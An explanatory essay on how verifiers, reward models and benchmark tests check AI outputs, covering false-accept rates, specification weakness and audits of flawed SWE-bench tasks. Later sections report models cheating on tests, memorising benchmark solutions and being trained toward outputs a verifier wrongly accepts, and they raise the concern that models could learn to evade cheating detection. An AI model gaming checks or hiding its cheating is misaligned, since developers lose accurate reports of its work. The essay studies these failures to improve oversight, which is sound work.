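| Always deliver the highest score | 2,000 | 387 (19%) | 0 |
| Deliver it if the score is above 0 | 1,749 | 210 (12%) | 251 |
| Deliver it if the score is above the calibrated threshold | 1,116 | 63 (5.6%) | 884 |

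The 70% drop makes the improvement look larger than it is, because the system also delivered 36% fewer reviews. The unacceptable share of delivered reviews roughly halved, and most of the withheld reviews were acceptable.

The calibration also misses the prompts on which the reward model is most wrong, so the thresholds don't account for them. Rho finds difficult prompts by drawing 150 responses to each prompt and counting how many the reward model approves. If the reward model often approves bad responses to a prompt, that prompt looks easy and is left out of the calibration.

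For a hard constraint, a developer with a good verifier can use it to remove C and D, so the reward model doesn't need to find the pass mark. A reward model trained on preference pairs can then choose the well-made A over the clumsy B. Comparisons suit that choice, and a mistake would do little harm because both files load.

### A small error rate can ruin the guarantee

Verifiers make mistakes, and the harm depends on how many invalid outputs they have to reject. Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs, of which 1% are valid. The verifier accepts all 100 valid programs, but it also wrongly accepts 198 (2%) of the 9,900 invalid ones. Of the 298 programs that pass, 66% are invalid.

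In general, let $f$ be the chance that the verifier accepts an invalid output and $t$ the chance that it accepts a valid one. Among accepted outputs,

$$\frac{P(\text{invalid})}{P(\text{valid})} = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{f}{t}$$

The verifier multiplies the odds of an invalid output by $f/t$, much as training multiplied them by $e^{-g/\beta}$. With $f = 2\%$ and $t = 100\%$, the result depends almost entirely on the model:

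| Valid outputs before checking | Invalid outputs among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

Training and checking therefore work well together. A verifier that is good enough for a strong model may be nearly useless for a weak one, or for the strong model on harder prompts.

Retrying doesn't change the share of accepted outputs that are invalid, but it does increase the number that the system delivers. For the model with 1% valid outputs:

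| Attempts allowed | Delivers a valid output | Delivers an invalid output | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 74% |
| 100 | 32% | 63% | 5% |

When no valid output exists, the system should always abstain. But if it makes 100 attempts, the same verifier will still accept at least one invalid output in 87% of cases. If only 1% of attempts are valid, the verifier must wrongly accept no more than about one in 10,000 invalid outputs to keep them below 1% of all accepted outputs.

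These figures are calculated as if the verifier's mistakes were random, but many are systematic. For example, a verifier with no rule about dates will accept every undated invoice that is otherwise correct. For that kind of failure, $f$ is 100%, and running the same check again won't catch it.

### What a pass establishes

A verifier is sound if every output it accepts has the property it is supposed to check. It is complete if it accepts every output that has the property. The guarantee depends only on soundness. Incompleteness causes unnecessary retries and errors, but it doesn't let invalid outputs through.

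A proof checker is sound for the theorem as stated, because it inspects every step and rejects any that doesn't follow. A compiler that works correctly is similarly reliable about the rules it enforces, such as syntax. Either can contain bugs, but neither relies on checking only a sample. This reliability lets developers use proof checkers in very large searches. Tan notes that the Goedel-Prover system tried up to 25,600 candidate proofs for its hardest problems and kept the first that worked. If the checker wrongly accepted one bad proof in 10,000, a search of that length would "prove" 92% of false theorems.

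A test suite, by contrast, runs the program on a sample of inputs. If a fault affects a share $\varphi$ of possible inputs, and a developer draws $k$ test inputs at random, the fault goes unnoticed with probability $(1-\varphi)^k$. With 100 tests, a fault that affects 1% of inputs goes unnoticed 37% of the time, and one that affects one input in 10,000 goes unnoticed 99% of the time. Well-chosen tests catch more faults than random ones, but poorly chosen tests can miss even a gross error. For example, the faulty program that computes `quantity + unit_price` gives the right answer for two boxes at 2 euros each and for three boxes at 1.50 euros each.

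A formal proof covers every possible input, so it would catch that fault if the specification described the total correctly. But somebody has to write the specification, and it may be too weak. Suppose it requires only that the total be at least the unit price whenever the quantity is one or more. Both the correct program and the one that adds instead of multiplying meet this requirement. The checker would rightly accept a proof for either program, and Marta Ruiz would still get a bill for 15 euros instead of 36. The head-to-head experiments showed that models in Tan's own training runs learned to exploit specifications of this kind.

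Writing a good specification can be slow even for experts. Tan reports that in one well-known project to check an advanced mathematical result by computer, a team of mathematicians spent a month translating just the statement of a key theorem into Lean. For everyday software, the specification may be harder to get right than the program.

### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports for open-source software. The model receives the report and the code, but not the tests, and its fix counts as correct if every test passes. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and removing the flawed ones.

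OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check. The company audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests require details of the solution that the description doesn't specify | 35.5% |
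| The tests check extra features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail. Another problem describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others.

The audited problems were unusually troublesome, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, no model could fairly score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

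OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce parts of the problems or their solutions, evidently from training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter that the tests required but the problem didn't mention. A verifier that requires details the problem leaves out can favour a model that has memorised the original fix over one that can work out a correct fix.

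If a verifier is unsound, wrong rejections also raise the share of invalid outputs among those accepted, because they lower $t$. In the earlier example, suppose the verifier still accepts 2% of invalid programs but now accepts only 40% of valid ones. The share of accepted programs that are invalid then rises from 66% to 83%. Wrong rejections don't affect a sound verifier's guarantee, because it accepts no invalid programs.

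### Tests that accept incomplete programs

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing the 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their judgements 249 were broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

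Many of the flaws were the same as before: tests demanded unstated details. But the audit also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents and the researcher identified this as the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. This is the more dangerous error for a hard constraint, and the two reviews differed most on it. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the true share could be higher.

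The pass rates show that models passed some broken tasks. In eight months, frontier models had improved from 23.3% to 80.3%, and the higher score means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, leaving 531, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Some of those fixes may have been correct, but passing a broken test is poor evidence of that. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions instead of solving the tasks.

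### When a model cheats on the test

A model can also pass by exploiting the test itself. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected cheating more often in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

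METR summarises performance as a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it had detected cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
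| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three rows use the same model and outputs. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most, which helps explain the very wide interval in the second row. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

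The usual rule makes the most sense for a hard constraint, since an output that passes by cheating hasn't met the requirement. But any cheating METR missed still counts as success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. It could also be too low, if the model would have honestly solved some of the tasks it failed for cheating had it not found a shortcut. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so a verifier's error rate with one prompt may not hold with another.

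### Using one verifier for training and checking

Cheating is more likely when a developer rewards a model for passing a verifier and then uses the same verifier to check the finished outputs. Training makes the model more likely to produce whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong outputs that it accepts by mistake.

Take the model with 1% valid outputs and the verifier that wrongly accepts 2% of the invalid ones. Before training, 1% of outputs are valid, about 2% are invalid but accepted, and 97% fail the check. With a reward of 1 for every accepted output and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an accepted output against a rejected one by about 22,000:

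| | Before training | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1.0% | 33.5% |
| Invalid but accepted | 2.0% | 66.3% |
| Rejected | 97.0% | 0.1% |

The developer would see the pass rate rise from 3% to 99.9%, but two thirds of the outputs would still be invalid. Running the same verifier again before delivery would catch almost none of these. Actual training could do better or worse than this optimum, depending on whether the model first finds valid solutions or errors the verifier accepts.

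A second verifier helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also accepts 2% of invalid outputs, independently of the first, only 0.04% of invalid outputs pass both. For the untrained model, that would cut the share of accepted outputs that are invalid from 66% to about 4%. But two test suites based on the same misunderstanding of the requirement will tend to accept the same faulty programs. At least one check should also stay out of training, so the model can't learn to satisfy it without meeting the requirement.

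METR says it could become more concerned if future models were caught cheating far less often, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

A more direct precaution is to have people inspect a random sample of the outputs that passed. If they examine 300 and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are invalid, provided the reviewers would notice any error in the sample. This estimate doesn't require knowing $p$, $f$ or $t$, but it applies only to the current model and similar requests, so the developer needs a new sample after further training.
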